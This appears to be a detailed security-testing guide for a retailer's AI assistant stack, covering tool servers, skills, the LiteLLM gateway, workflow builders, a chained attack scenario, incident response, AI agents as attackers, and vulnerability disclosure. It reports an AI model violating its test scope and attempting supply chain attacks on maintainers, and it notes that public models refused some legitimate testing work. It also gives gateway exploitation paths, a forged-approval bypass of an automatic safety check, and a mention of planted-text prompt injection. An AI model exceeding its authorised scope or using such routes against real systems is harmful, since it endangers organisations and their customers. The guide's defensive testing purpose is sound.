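The earlier of the two code studies found tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers, while the later one, by Kraishan, found none in 14,353. Kraishan's scanner recognizes only openly worded instructions, so it would miss disguised ones. Scanner accuracy also varies a lot by type of flaw. In Kraishan's hand-checked sample, only 7 of 42 command-injection alarms were real, so the studies' similar totals of 7.2% and 7.6% may be a coincidence.

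Most of the servers in Kraishan's 7.6% have code that leaves them open to strangers, for example by switching off the login. Published CVEs show a different pattern. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 MCP flaws among 119 records, and most involved command injection, reading files outside the permitted folder, or running an attacker's code. Researchers are probably more likely to request a CVE for a dramatic flaw than for a missing password. Testers should therefore check first whether a server answers without a login. Padilla's 91.8% is weaker evidence of open servers, because a server without OAuth, a standard for granting limited access, may still require an ordinary key.

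A tool server's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. The share of servers with a serious alarm was lowest in the most popular tenth, at 7.5%, but showed no clear pattern across the other tenths. Servers that had changed silently had about three times the odds of such an alarm, so a server's version history may be a better warning sign than its star count.

The figures for skills vary even more. *SkillProbe* (2026), the source of the 26.1% figure, also reports that skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have a weakness. A skill can have a weakness without being malicious, and only 0.16% of the larger sample was malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026), however, cites a Cisco estimate of more than 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, roughly 20% of the total.

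Both could be right, because a few attackers upload many skills at once. One actor accounted for 54.1% of malicious activity in the larger sample. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious ClawHub skills by hand and counted renamed copies separately. The risk therefore depends heavily on the registry and the date.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 86.3% of them included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The testers can imitate this with a harmless skill that requires a canary package from the stand-in registry. If the agent installs the package, the retailer's review of the skill's own files isn't enough.

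### Permission flaws in LiteLLM

Besides its two malicious releases, LiteLLM had several ordinary security flaws in 2026, many in its permission checks. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains how a regular user could become an administrator. Each LiteLLM key can carry a list of permitted routes. The list was supposed to restrict the key, but one check also used it to grant access, and users could write their own lists. Another function let users edit their own records, including their role. As administrators, they could run code on the server.

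*Breaking LiteLLM* (Shriki, 2026), a Wiz report published in September, describes a scan of 3,074 gateways on the public internet. About 295 (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no login. The report also describes a flaw, which attackers have exploited, in LiteLLM's separate login for MCP tools. If LiteLLM didn't recognize a key, it treated the key as possibly belonging to an outside service and let the request through.

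The security company Check Point published two more flaws on October 13. According to *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026), the first let any user change the gateway's settings and potentially run code, and the second let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and collect the providers' keys. *LiteLLMの脆弱性* (三村, 2026) had already reported in early September that the security company Zenity had seen attempts to exploit the first flaw.

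Version 1.83.9 fixed both October flaws. Obsidian Security dates the next version, 1.83.10, to April 22, so the fix was probably almost six months old when Check Point published. A retailer that stopped at 1.83.9 would still have had part of the problem Obsidian Security found, which was not fully fixed until 1.83.14. On December 6, OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10* (2026) listed another critical flaw, which lets attackers read files from the server without logging in. It affects all these versions and some newer ones.

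The version number is therefore only a start. Check Point also advises companies to "verify permissions in practice". On a staging copy with canary keys, the testers try the following:

- **Login.** They send the default key, a nonsense key and no key to every route, including the one for MCP tools.
- **Promotion.** From an ordinary account, they try to create a key with more rights than the account has, and to change the account's own role.
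- **Redirection.** As each role, they try to point a model's address at a server the team controls, and check whether the canary provider key arrives there.
- **Stored keys.** They list the names of the secrets in the gateway's environment. LiteLLM can encrypt provider keys in its database, but the key that decrypts them is on the same server. Encryption protects a stolen backup, but it doesn't help once an intruder is inside the gateway.
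- **Logs.** They type a made-up card number into the chat, search every log for it, and list who can read those logs.

One test produces altered answers, the second harmful outcome in the scope. LiteLLM supports callbacks, small programs that run on every request and can rewrite the model's answer. The testers install a harmless callback that adds the marker sentence to a test customer's answer, then ask the engineers to find the cause. Callbacks loaded from the configuration file don't appear on LiteLLM's administration page, so engineers who look only there won't find it.

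Even with every flaw fixed, a LiteLLM administrator can register a tool server that runs as a program on the gateway's machine. Obsidian Security considers this a trade-off rather than a bug. The retailer should therefore assume that every gateway administrator can run code on the machine that holds the provider keys, and remove the role from anyone who only needs to read usage reports.

### Workflow builders

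Langflow, Flowise and n8n let staff build automated workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. These tools can run code by design, and they store credentials for the systems they connect. The retailer's marketing team may have set one up without telling the engineers.

Attackers act quickly on flaws in these programs. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes a Langflow flaw that let anyone run code without logging in. The first attack on Sysdig's decoy servers came about 20 hours after the advisory, before any public attack code existed. One attacker copied the server's environment variables, which usually include database passwords and model providers' keys.

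Attackers also exploit old flaws. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), a notice from the country's cyber security agency, warned in May that attackers were exploiting a flaw Langflow had patched in December 2025. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* describes another flaw, which lets strangers take control of default installations up to and including version 1.10.0.

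Counts of exposed servers can overstate how many are vulnerable. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 12,000–15,000 Flowise servers on the internet when attackers began exploiting a flaw in Flowise's code for custom MCP servers. That count includes servers with the fix.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers* cites Cyera's estimate of 100,000 potentially exposed servers. But Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) explains that the attack works only if someone has built a web form that accepts uploads without checking their type. As with the Ollama flaw, the fix came out well before the advisory, in this case by 50 days.

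Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)*, found a flaw in n8n, which let workflow authors run Python but blocked a few dangerous functions. n8n left open two other ways to run operating-system commands. With those commands, an ordinary workflow author could edit n8n's database, become an administrator and see every credential in the company. Tokarev and Itach recommend running such code in a separate environment with no access to secrets, because nobody can list every dangerous function in advance.

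The testers look for workflow builders on the office network and in the retailer's cloud accounts. In a staging copy, they log in as an ordinary author and run a harmless step that lists environment variable names and checks whether it can open the builder's database. If the step can open the database, every author effectively has administrator access, regardless of the role shown in the user list.

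### What strict approval costs

Under a strict policy, the retailer would allow only approved versions of approved tools, and a person would confirm every risky action. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that developers already use approval requests, lists of permitted tools, and logging. The drift and malware figures are good reasons to keep a list of permitted tools, but each control makes the assistant slower or less useful.

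Kraishan's data suggest that the list would take little work to maintain. The 8,900 servers had 16,627 recorded changes in at most 11 months, or about 1.9 each. At that rate, the retailer's three servers would need about six new reviews a year, plus some for changes the registry doesn't record. Analysts who want to try 100 servers would need about 200 reviews a year. If each review takes a week, some analysts will install tools without asking, and the retailer will lose track of what it runs. It is better to let them experiment in a sandbox with public data and keep the strict list for tools that pay, send or change something.

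Confirming every action costs much more. Suppose 5% of the assistant's 10,000 daily messages lead to a refund, and an employee needs two minutes to check each one:

500 × 2 minutes = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours a day.

If only a tenth of refunds exceed $50 and the retailer checks only those, the work falls to less than two hours. A shorter list should also reduce careless approvals. The testers can measure these as they did with the model-file alarms, by adding one obviously wrong test refund. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends trying urgent wording.

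An approval step can also fail if it depends on the gateway. Obsidian Security demonstrated this with a coding agent whose actions needed approval from an automatic safety check. The check's messages passed through the compromised gateway, which altered them so that a forged action looked safe. The retailer's refund server should therefore get each confirmation directly from the employee's login, not through the gateway.

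### Short-lived credentials for each user

The retailer could also replace the framework's all-purpose tool key with tokens that are each limited to one customer. When Ana logs in, a login service issues a token that lasts ten minutes and works only for her orders. The refund server then rejects a refund on another customer's order, even if the model submits the request, and records that the request came from Ana's session.

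Short-lived tokens for each customer also limit what an intruder can reach. Suppose the retailer has 200,000 customers, and 2,000 of them use the assistant each day, spread evenly over 24 hours. An intruder who steals a shared key can reach all 200,000 accounts, while one who spends an hour inside the framework collecting tokens can reach about 83, and only until each token expires.

Text planted in a document can still make the assistant do anything Ana is allowed to do, such as returning an order she wanted to keep. Visitors have no login, so their tools need separate, tight limits. The login service becomes the new target because it can issue tokens for everyone. The testers check that the framework can't request a token for a customer who isn't logged in.

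The model providers' keys belong to the retailer, not Ana, so per-user tokens don't protect them. If a provider offers short-lived keys, a stolen key works only for a limited time, but code running inside the gateway can still copy each key as the gateway uses it.

A tool server can also misuse Ana's token by forwarding it to another service, where the server's actions will be logged as hers. Kraishan calls this token passthrough and, after correcting for false alarms, estimates that about 0.5% of the scanned servers do it. To limit the damage, each token should work at only one server. The testers present a test customer's order-server token to the refund server, then try it at the order server, once after the customer logs out and once after ten minutes. All three attempts should fail.

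## Running a full attack scenario and measuring the response

By the end of the layer tests, the retailer's team has a list of weaknesses. Several look minor, but together they let one bad package update expose every customer's orders. A build script installs the newest version of a package. The gateway's container can contact any address on the internet. The gateway's service account can read every stored secret, and the order database accepts a login from any pod that has the password. An engineer who read these one at a time might reasonably leave each until next month.

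A test that covers only one layer can't show whether an attacker could combine weaknesses across layers, or whether anyone would notice. After two tests of proprietary agent products, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues point out in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) that software agents make such combinations more likely because they interact with many layers at once.

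### From a package update to a customer's order

The retailer has two tester-days for its final scenarios. This scenario starts with the theft of the model providers' keys, one of the two harmful outcomes in the scope, and continues to an order record to show what else the same intruder could reach.

The testers place three harmless objects in staging: a marked version of a package that the gateway loads, a canary provider key among the gateway's stored keys, and an order for an invented customer. One of the three people who know about the scenario sends staging's alerts to the staff who watch production. The alerts don't carry a label showing where they come from, because staff might ignore them if they did.

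Under the rules of engagement, the marked package only reports that it has run. The testers carry out the later steps by hand from a command line in the gateway's container.

| Step | Condition that lets it succeed | Control that should stop it | Trace it should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The build installs the marked package | The build takes new releases automatically | A lock file with hashes, or the three-day wait | A new version in the build log and a new image digest |
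| 2. The package runs and contacts the team's server | The container can reach any outside address | A list of permitted addresses | An unknown address in the connection log |
| 3. The testers read the canary provider key and try it from outside | Code in the gateway can read its stored keys | None that is complete; short-lived keys limit the harm | Use of a key that no program uses |
| 4. The testers use the gateway's service account to read the order database's password | The account's role covers every stored secret | A role limited to named items, or no token at all | An unusual read in the cluster's audit log |
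| 5. The testers log in to the database and read the invented order | The database accepts connections from any pod | Network rules that admit only the order server | A login from a new address, and a query for a record that nobody needs |

If a control stops a step, the testers record that the control worked, and the retailer's contact helps them past it so that they can test the remaining controls. The report marks every step that the testers completed with this help.

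Limiting the service account's role blocks the route to the orders but does not protect the provider keys, which the gateway needs for its normal work. Protecting those keys depends on the first two controls and a quick response. In March, LiteLLM's *Security Update* gave some evidence for the first control, reporting that a deployment path with pinned dependencies did not rely on the compromised packages.

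Real malware has collected much the same things. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) lists what the October release took, including provider keys from the gateway's database, Kubernetes and cloud credentials, and environment variables. The malware sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own, so a list of permitted addresses would probably have blocked the transfer.

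### What to measure

| Measure | Start | End | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | The marked package runs | A person reports that something is wrong | Stopping when an alert appears that nobody has read |
| Time to list affected systems | That report | Staff have a complete list | Stopping at the first copy |
| Time to revoke credentials | Staff begin replacing keys | Every service refuses every old key | Stopping when staff have issued the new keys |
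| Share of steps detected | Step 1 | The last step | Counting log entries as detections |

The testers also record the total time from the first event to the last refusal, because staff can do some of this work in parallel.

Suppose all five steps succeed. Four leave a log entry, two raise an alert, and a person acts on one, the use of the canary key. The share detected is one in five. Which step is detected also matters, because shutting down the gateway after step 3 protects the order database, but noticing the attack only at the database login is too late.

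An exercise measures each response time only once. Staff who notice the intruder within 40 minutes on a Tuesday afternoon may still take all night on a Saturday.

### Ten hours against four and a half

The October LiteLLM release, which was downloaded about 49,000 times, shows how fast the retailer would have to respond. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. No affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach when the article appeared on October 26.

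Suppose one of the retailer's jobs installed the release as soon as it appeared. The retailer needs 1 hour to learn of the attack, 3 to find its copies of the release and 6 to replace its keys.

| Time since upload | The October attack | The retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The release appears on PyPI | A job installs it |
| 27 minutes | A researcher reports it | |
| 1 hour | | Staff learn of it |
| About 1 hour 20 minutes | LiteLLM's staff learn of it | |
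| 1 hour 44 minutes | PyPI quarantines it | |
| 2 hours 41 minutes | Docker Hub stops offering the images | |
| 4 hours | | Staff have found every copy |
| About 4 hours 30 minutes | The attacker is trying stolen credentials | |
| 10 hours | | Staff have replaced the last key |

If staff replace the nine secrets from the blast-radius count one at a time, at 40 minutes each, the retailer finishes five and a half hours too late. Staff are still replacing the first secret when the attacker starts. The hour allowed for learning of the attack is also optimistic, because the retailer would have to find out before LiteLLM did.

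Changing the order of the work helps more than hurrying. Once staff know that the gateway ran the bad release, they can stop its container and start replacing keys while colleagues look for other copies of the release. If they begin with the cloud credential and the two provider keys, those three are safe after three hours. The whole response takes seven hours instead of ten, provided the search doesn't turn up more keys.

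The four and a half hours come from one attack and are counted from the upload. For a job that installed the release at 13:20 UTC, just before the quarantine, the retailer had less than three hours. The attacker may also have tried other keys earlier without anyone noticing.

Staff need to clean up before they hand out new keys, because a gateway that is still infected can leak those too. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malware could load more code from outside. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* advises deleting the malicious files before reinstalling the package with pip, because pip would run the startup file again. With containers, it is simpler to start a new one from a clean image.

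The search also has to cover the right period. A search limited to PyPI installations before the quarantine would miss containers that started from the bad Docker images up to an hour later. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that published estimates of the period for the March attack range from about 40 minutes to more than six hours. The retailer should search the longest published period and then check its own caches.

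Overlooked keys remain dangerous long after the attack. In August, almost five months after the March release, researchers were still reporting large collections of data stolen through it, but their estimates of the scale varied widely.

The people who can revoke a key may be asleep during an attack. Jensen and Wang explain that LiteLLM's Docker images stayed up longer than its PyPI release because staff had to wake the colleagues with access. For each key, the retailer should name two people who can replace it, and the testers should phone one of them at night.

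### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a key that looks real but that no program or employee uses, so anyone who tries it has almost certainly been looking where they shouldn't. The retailer can make one by creating a cloud account with no permissions, or a provider key with a very low spending limit, and setting an alert for any use.

Canaries belong in the places that past malware has searched. Willison (2026) lists where the March malware looked, including command histories and the folders that hold SSH, Amazon, Azure, Kubernetes and Docker credentials. The retailer should put a different canary in each important place, such as the gateway's database, the build machine and the analysts' laptops. An alert then shows which machine leaked, so staff know to replace every other key on it.

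A canary key triggers an alert only when someone uses it. In October, that might have been four and a half hours after the theft, so canaries can't replace monitoring of outgoing connections. An attacker who steals thousands of keys may also never try the canary, so the lack of an alert doesn't prove that nobody took it.

Canary credentials are especially useful to this team because the scope limits production testing to checks on alerts. A tester uses a production canary from an outside address and times how long it takes for a person to call. If nobody calls within a day, the retailer has a serious problem with its alerts, regardless of the results in staging.

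### Announced, unannounced and on paper

An exercise can't measure whether defenders would notice an attack if they know about it in advance. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI agents on a university's live network. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the results show what the testers could find, but not whether the defenders would have caught them.

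An unannounced exercise tests whether staff notice an attack, but staff who believe it is real may take the live assistant offline or revoke a key that customers depend on. The deconfliction contact therefore has to answer at once, confirm that it is an exercise, and should then let staff continue their response in staging. The retailer would do well to run an announced exercise first, to fix missing logs and wrong phone numbers, and run an unannounced one once the response has a chance of working.

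Teams that can't test live can hold a tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible talk through an attack. The October release makes a good script. The leader reads out each event, with its time in UTC, and asks for something specific:

- **12:06.** A researcher reports that LiteLLM 1.107.0 is malicious. Who at the retailer would see this, and where does LiteLLM run?
- **13:23.** PyPI quarantines the release. Which containers, caches and laptops already have a copy?
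- **14:20.** Docker Hub stops offering the bad images. Which keys could each copy reach, and who can replace them?
- **About 16:10.** Someone uses the retailer's cloud account to list the available AI models. Which log records that, and who reads it?

Participants should open the log or permissions page instead of describing it. For the third question, the leader can announce that the only person who can replace the payment credential is on a plane. A tabletop exercise reveals missing logs, access and contacts in an afternoon. It can't show how long the work takes, because people describing a task tend to leave out the parts that go wrong.

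### Human testers and AI agents

Lin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of human and AI attackers on a real system. Ten professionals and several AI agents attacked a network of about 8,000 machines, and the researchers compared up to ten hours of work from each. The better version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent system, came second overall. Nine of the 11 flaws it reported were real, and it cost about $59 an hour, compared with the researchers' figure of $60 for a human professional. The other version cost $18 an hour, but only 55% of its findings were valid and it beat only five of the ten professionals.

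ARTEMIS and the professionals each found flaws that the other missed. Four in five professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page, which ARTEMIS overlooked. ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals abandoned because their browsers would not load its page. Most of the 49 flaws the professionals found were each spotted by only one or two of them, so a single tester of any kind will miss a lot.

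ARTEMIS had two weaknesses that matter in a chained scenario. It tended to report a flaw and move on, while the best professionals used one flaw to look for the next. It also reported a successful login when the server had only sent it back to the login page. The invented order guards against such mistakes because the agent must return the order's number to succeed.

The models in that study date from 2025, and newer ones do much better. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 found an unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for AI workflows, but did not fully compromise one of the study's test networks.

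By December, two newer OpenAI models were succeeding on a harder target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

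| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The conditions favored the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The tests are strong evidence that the models can find and follow a long attack path without help, but they don't show whether the models could do it while a security team was trying to stop them.

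Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 59% success rate on complete attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the hardest in a separate set. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) found that every AI testing system it evaluated missed many flaws. Repeating the test widened coverage for some systems, but for others false alarms accumulated until repetition became impractical.

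The retailer can use an agent to search for attack routes and a person to choose the scenario, check the evidence and judge the staff's response. The public version of a model may refuse some of the work, as two agent systems did in Lin and colleagues' study. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model violated its scope in independent tests, so an agent also needs the firewall and halt drill from the rules of engagement.

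### The attacker to assume

A five-step attack used to require days of skilled work, so a small company had some reason to think nobody would bother attacking it. At $168 an attempt, attacking 100 companies once each would cost $16,800 in model fees. Criminals can't readily get GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but that protection may not last, and many attacks don't need such a strong model.

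Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploit familiar weaknesses by combining software written for red teams with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Models that broke into real systems during evaluations last summer also mostly used basic methods, such as trying exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

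An AI agent played a part in LiteLLM's March compromise. According to SOCRadar, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole the first token from the Trivy project in late February.

The retailer should therefore assume an attacker who works through the night, tries every minor weakness and loses little by failing. The attacker will probably use known techniques, but AISI's results make it unsafe to rely on that. The retailer should still list a weakness for fixing even if it can do harm only in combination with four others.

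### How often to repeat it

In April 2026, a model completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time. Less than eight months later, two models were beating AISI's hardest simulation. An annual exercise may therefore test the retailer against an outdated attacker. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the December results by urging organizations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours.

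The $168 model fee is only part of the cost of testing more often. The retailer's rules also require a person to watch the agent, which adds $924 per run (15.4 hours at $60 an hour). One run would cost about $1,090, and monthly runs about $13,100 a year, excluding the cost of checking the findings and repairing the staging environment.

No study has established the best interval, but the costs suggest different ones for different parts:

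- **Every month,** a tester uses one production canary credential without warning and times the response.
- **After a change to the gateway, its permissions or the build pipeline,** the testers rerun the five steps in staging. Scripts can do most of this because the route is already known.
- **Every three months,** an AI agent looks for new routes to the invented order, with a person watching.
- **Once a year,** people run the full scenario unannounced, including the search for affected systems and the replacement of every key.

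If the retailer can do only one of these besides the annual exercise, it should choose the monthly canary. It takes minutes, and detection matters because an unnoticed intruder has as much time as the attack needs.

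## Rating, reporting and retesting the findings

After 20 tester-days, the retailer has a list of weaknesses and too few engineers to fix them all this week. If it sorted the list by severity score, as many companies would, the most urgent problem would come last because it has no score.

### What the ratings measure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. A score of 4.0 or more is medium, 7.0 or more is high, and 9.0 or more is critical. In the widely used version 3.1, the basic score is usually the sum of two numbers, one for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and one for the damage. Take a flaw that lets a stranger seize full control over the network, without a login or anyone's help:

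Ease: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Damage: 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

The total is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. None of these numbers depends on the retailer's firewall or on the data its server can reach. CVSS has optional adjustments for these factors, but public records usually give only the base score.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog lists flaws that attackers have already used. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, usually from a supplier, gives a product's status for one flaw as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

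| Rating | Question it answers | What it leaves out for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe is the flaw? | How often a model passes on the attacker's text, and what its tools can do |
| EPSS | Will attackers somewhere exploit it soon? | Weaknesses without a CVE, and attacks that monitoring doesn't recognize |
| CISA's catalog | Have attackers used it? | Excess permissions, poisoned models and most malicious packages, which have no CVE |
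| VEX | Does it affect this product? | The buyer's own model, settings and connected tools |

CVSS has only two levels for attack complexity, so a planted instruction that works in 6 of 50 conversations may get the same score as one that works every time. For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends also considering how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. It warns against dismissing a rare outcome that would cause great harm.

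Filtering by severity also does little to shorten a list of AI flaws. In the advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected, 192 of 296 ratings (65%) were high or critical, counting an advisory once for each package registry it covers. Some projects reject CVSS. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, explains that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, labels its flaws only as low, medium, high or critical.

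### Three findings in the wrong order

Suppose the testers report these three findings:

- **Video flaw, CVSS 9.8.** A crafted video can run code on the inference server. The retailer's model accepts only text, and the server refused the testers' harmless picture and video on every route.
- **Status page, CVSS 5.3.** A page on the inference server's management port shows the server's settings to anyone who connects. At the retailer, the settings include an administrator key that can load an adapter and so alter customers' answers. Any program in the cluster can open the page, but outsiders can't.
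- **Order lookup, no CVE and no score.** A visitor who hasn't logged in can look up any order, the worst of the seven excess grants in the tool servers.

Sorting by severity puts the video flaw first and leaves out the order lookup. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that teams also need exploitation data, exposure and business impact to set priorities. The retailer can combine these in a rough estimate of yearly loss:

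| Finding | Chance of an attack in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 30% | $400,000 | $120,000 |
| Status page | 3% | $200,000 | $6,000 |
| Video flaw | 0.1% | $500,000 | $500 |

The probabilities are guesses, but the ranking would stay the same if any one of them were ten times too high or too low.

The retailer should therefore switch off the visitors' order lookup today, block the status page and replace the exposed key this week, and fix the video flaw in its next routine update. Until then, it can record its own VEX-style entry for that flaw: "Not affected. Attackers can't reach the vulnerable code. Check again if the model or the server's media settings change."

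A public exploit should raise a flaw's priority only if it works. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws. The most common reason Peterson's team at VulnCheck rejects a GitHub repository is that it contains no exploit code. Testers shouldn't run a stranger's exploit on a company machine, since it may be malware.

### Why 1.4% is not the retailer's risk

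The number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports VulnCheck's count of 100,222 and another tracker's count of 97,664 the next morning, up from 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the number of high and critical flaws in June was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before April. A company that tries to fix every high and critical flaw first therefore has far more to do than it had a year ago.

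Attackers exploit only a small part of this total. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, much as before, which would be about 1,400 of this year's flaws. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's threat researchers found a 105% rise in published flaws in a year, but a 37% rise in additions to CISA's catalog of exploited flaws. In October, Microsoft published 1,415 advisories, and attackers had exploited one of the flaws.

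It would be a mistake to give each of the retailer's AI components a 1.4% risk, in part because the share of published flaws that are exploited depends on how people count. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, partly because more organizations can now issue CVE identifiers, which increases the number of published flaws even if attackers' behavior stays the same. Many of the year's flaws are also only weeks old, so attackers have had little time to use them.

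AI servers also differ from the average program. Attackers tried the LMDeploy and Langflow flaws on decoys within a day of the advisories. Other attacks on AI software may go unrecorded if few companies monitor it. VulnCheck's separate figure of 1%, reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), covers flaws that AI found in any kind of software, so it doesn't show how often attackers exploit flaws in AI software.

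Even 1.4% would be less comforting than it sounds. If 30 published flaws affect the retailer's components and each independently has that chance, the chance that attackers are using at least one of them somewhere is

1 − (1 − 0.014)^30 ≈ 34%.

If the true share for AI components were 5%, the result would be 79%. Nobody has published a reliable share, so the retailer should check each reachable flaw individually.

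### Whom to tell

A mistake in the retailer's own settings concerns only the retailer, but a flaw in a third-party component also endangers the component's other users, and only the supplier can fix it for everyone.

| What the testers found | Whom to tell first |
|---|---|
| A flaw in an open-source component | The project, through its private security channel |
| A flaw in code copied from another project | Both projects |
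| A flaw in a commercial product or hosted service | The vendor's security contact |
| A malicious package or model | The registry or hub, at once, because others are still downloading it |
| Somebody else's leaked key | Its owner, or the company that issued it |

The contract should state who sends these reports. Otherwise the testers may assume that the retailer will, and the retailer may file the finding and forget to report it.

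A useful report gives the exact version and settings, the steps to reproduce the flaw with a harmless marker, what an attacker would gain and, if possible, a suggested fix. It leaves out the retailer's addresses, keys and customer data. The testers should read the project's policy before reporting a flaw. For example, curl asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-written text, and it doesn't accept reports by email.

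Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, keeping only high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) attributes the change to an "avalanche" of reports that has brought the main maintainers to their limit. Over 90% of the reports in recent years were below high severity. Public handling lets more people help, but it also lets attackers read about a flaw before a fix exists. That tradeoff is probably reasonable for curl's minor flaws, but private reporting is the safer default for a project without a public-reporting policy.

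### When to publish, and what to do about silence

Many security teams have given suppliers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic, which reports thousands of AI-found flaws, is shortening that period. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the rules for flaws reported from January 1, 2027:

| Step | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
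| Publishing a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Asking an outside coordinator for help if nobody answers | 30 days | 15 days |
| Sharing full technical details after a fix is available | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic argues that the old disclosure deadlines relied on nobody else finding the same flaw soon, but AI models increasingly find the same flaws. It allows more time for flaws that are hard to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure. An obvious objection is that a shorter deadline doesn't give an exhausted volunteer more hours to write a fix. If the volunteer misses the deadline, the flaw is published anyway and attackers can learn about it before users can patch it.

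The retailer sends one or two reports a year, so it can be more flexible. It can propose a 45-day deadline and extend it if the maintainer names a date for the fix. If nobody has answered after a week, the testers try a second contact, such as another maintainer, without revealing the flaw publicly. After 15 days without an answer, they ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to take over. If the coordinator gets no answer either, it can publish the flaw, as CERT/CC did with SGLang in July, so users can at least block the affected port.

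On the first day, the retailer protects itself by switching off the feature or closing the port. Once a fix exists, the retailer should also ask the project to publish an advisory. Some maintainers release a fix without one, which leaves other users' scanners with no record to match.

### The backlog of AI-found flaws

Reporting a flaw doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and its partners use AI to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic lists its findings in open-source projects in a public ledger. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, VulnCheck found that as of November 2 the ledger listed 217 findings as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers.

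VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 15 findings were marked "fixed" in about two months, while duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

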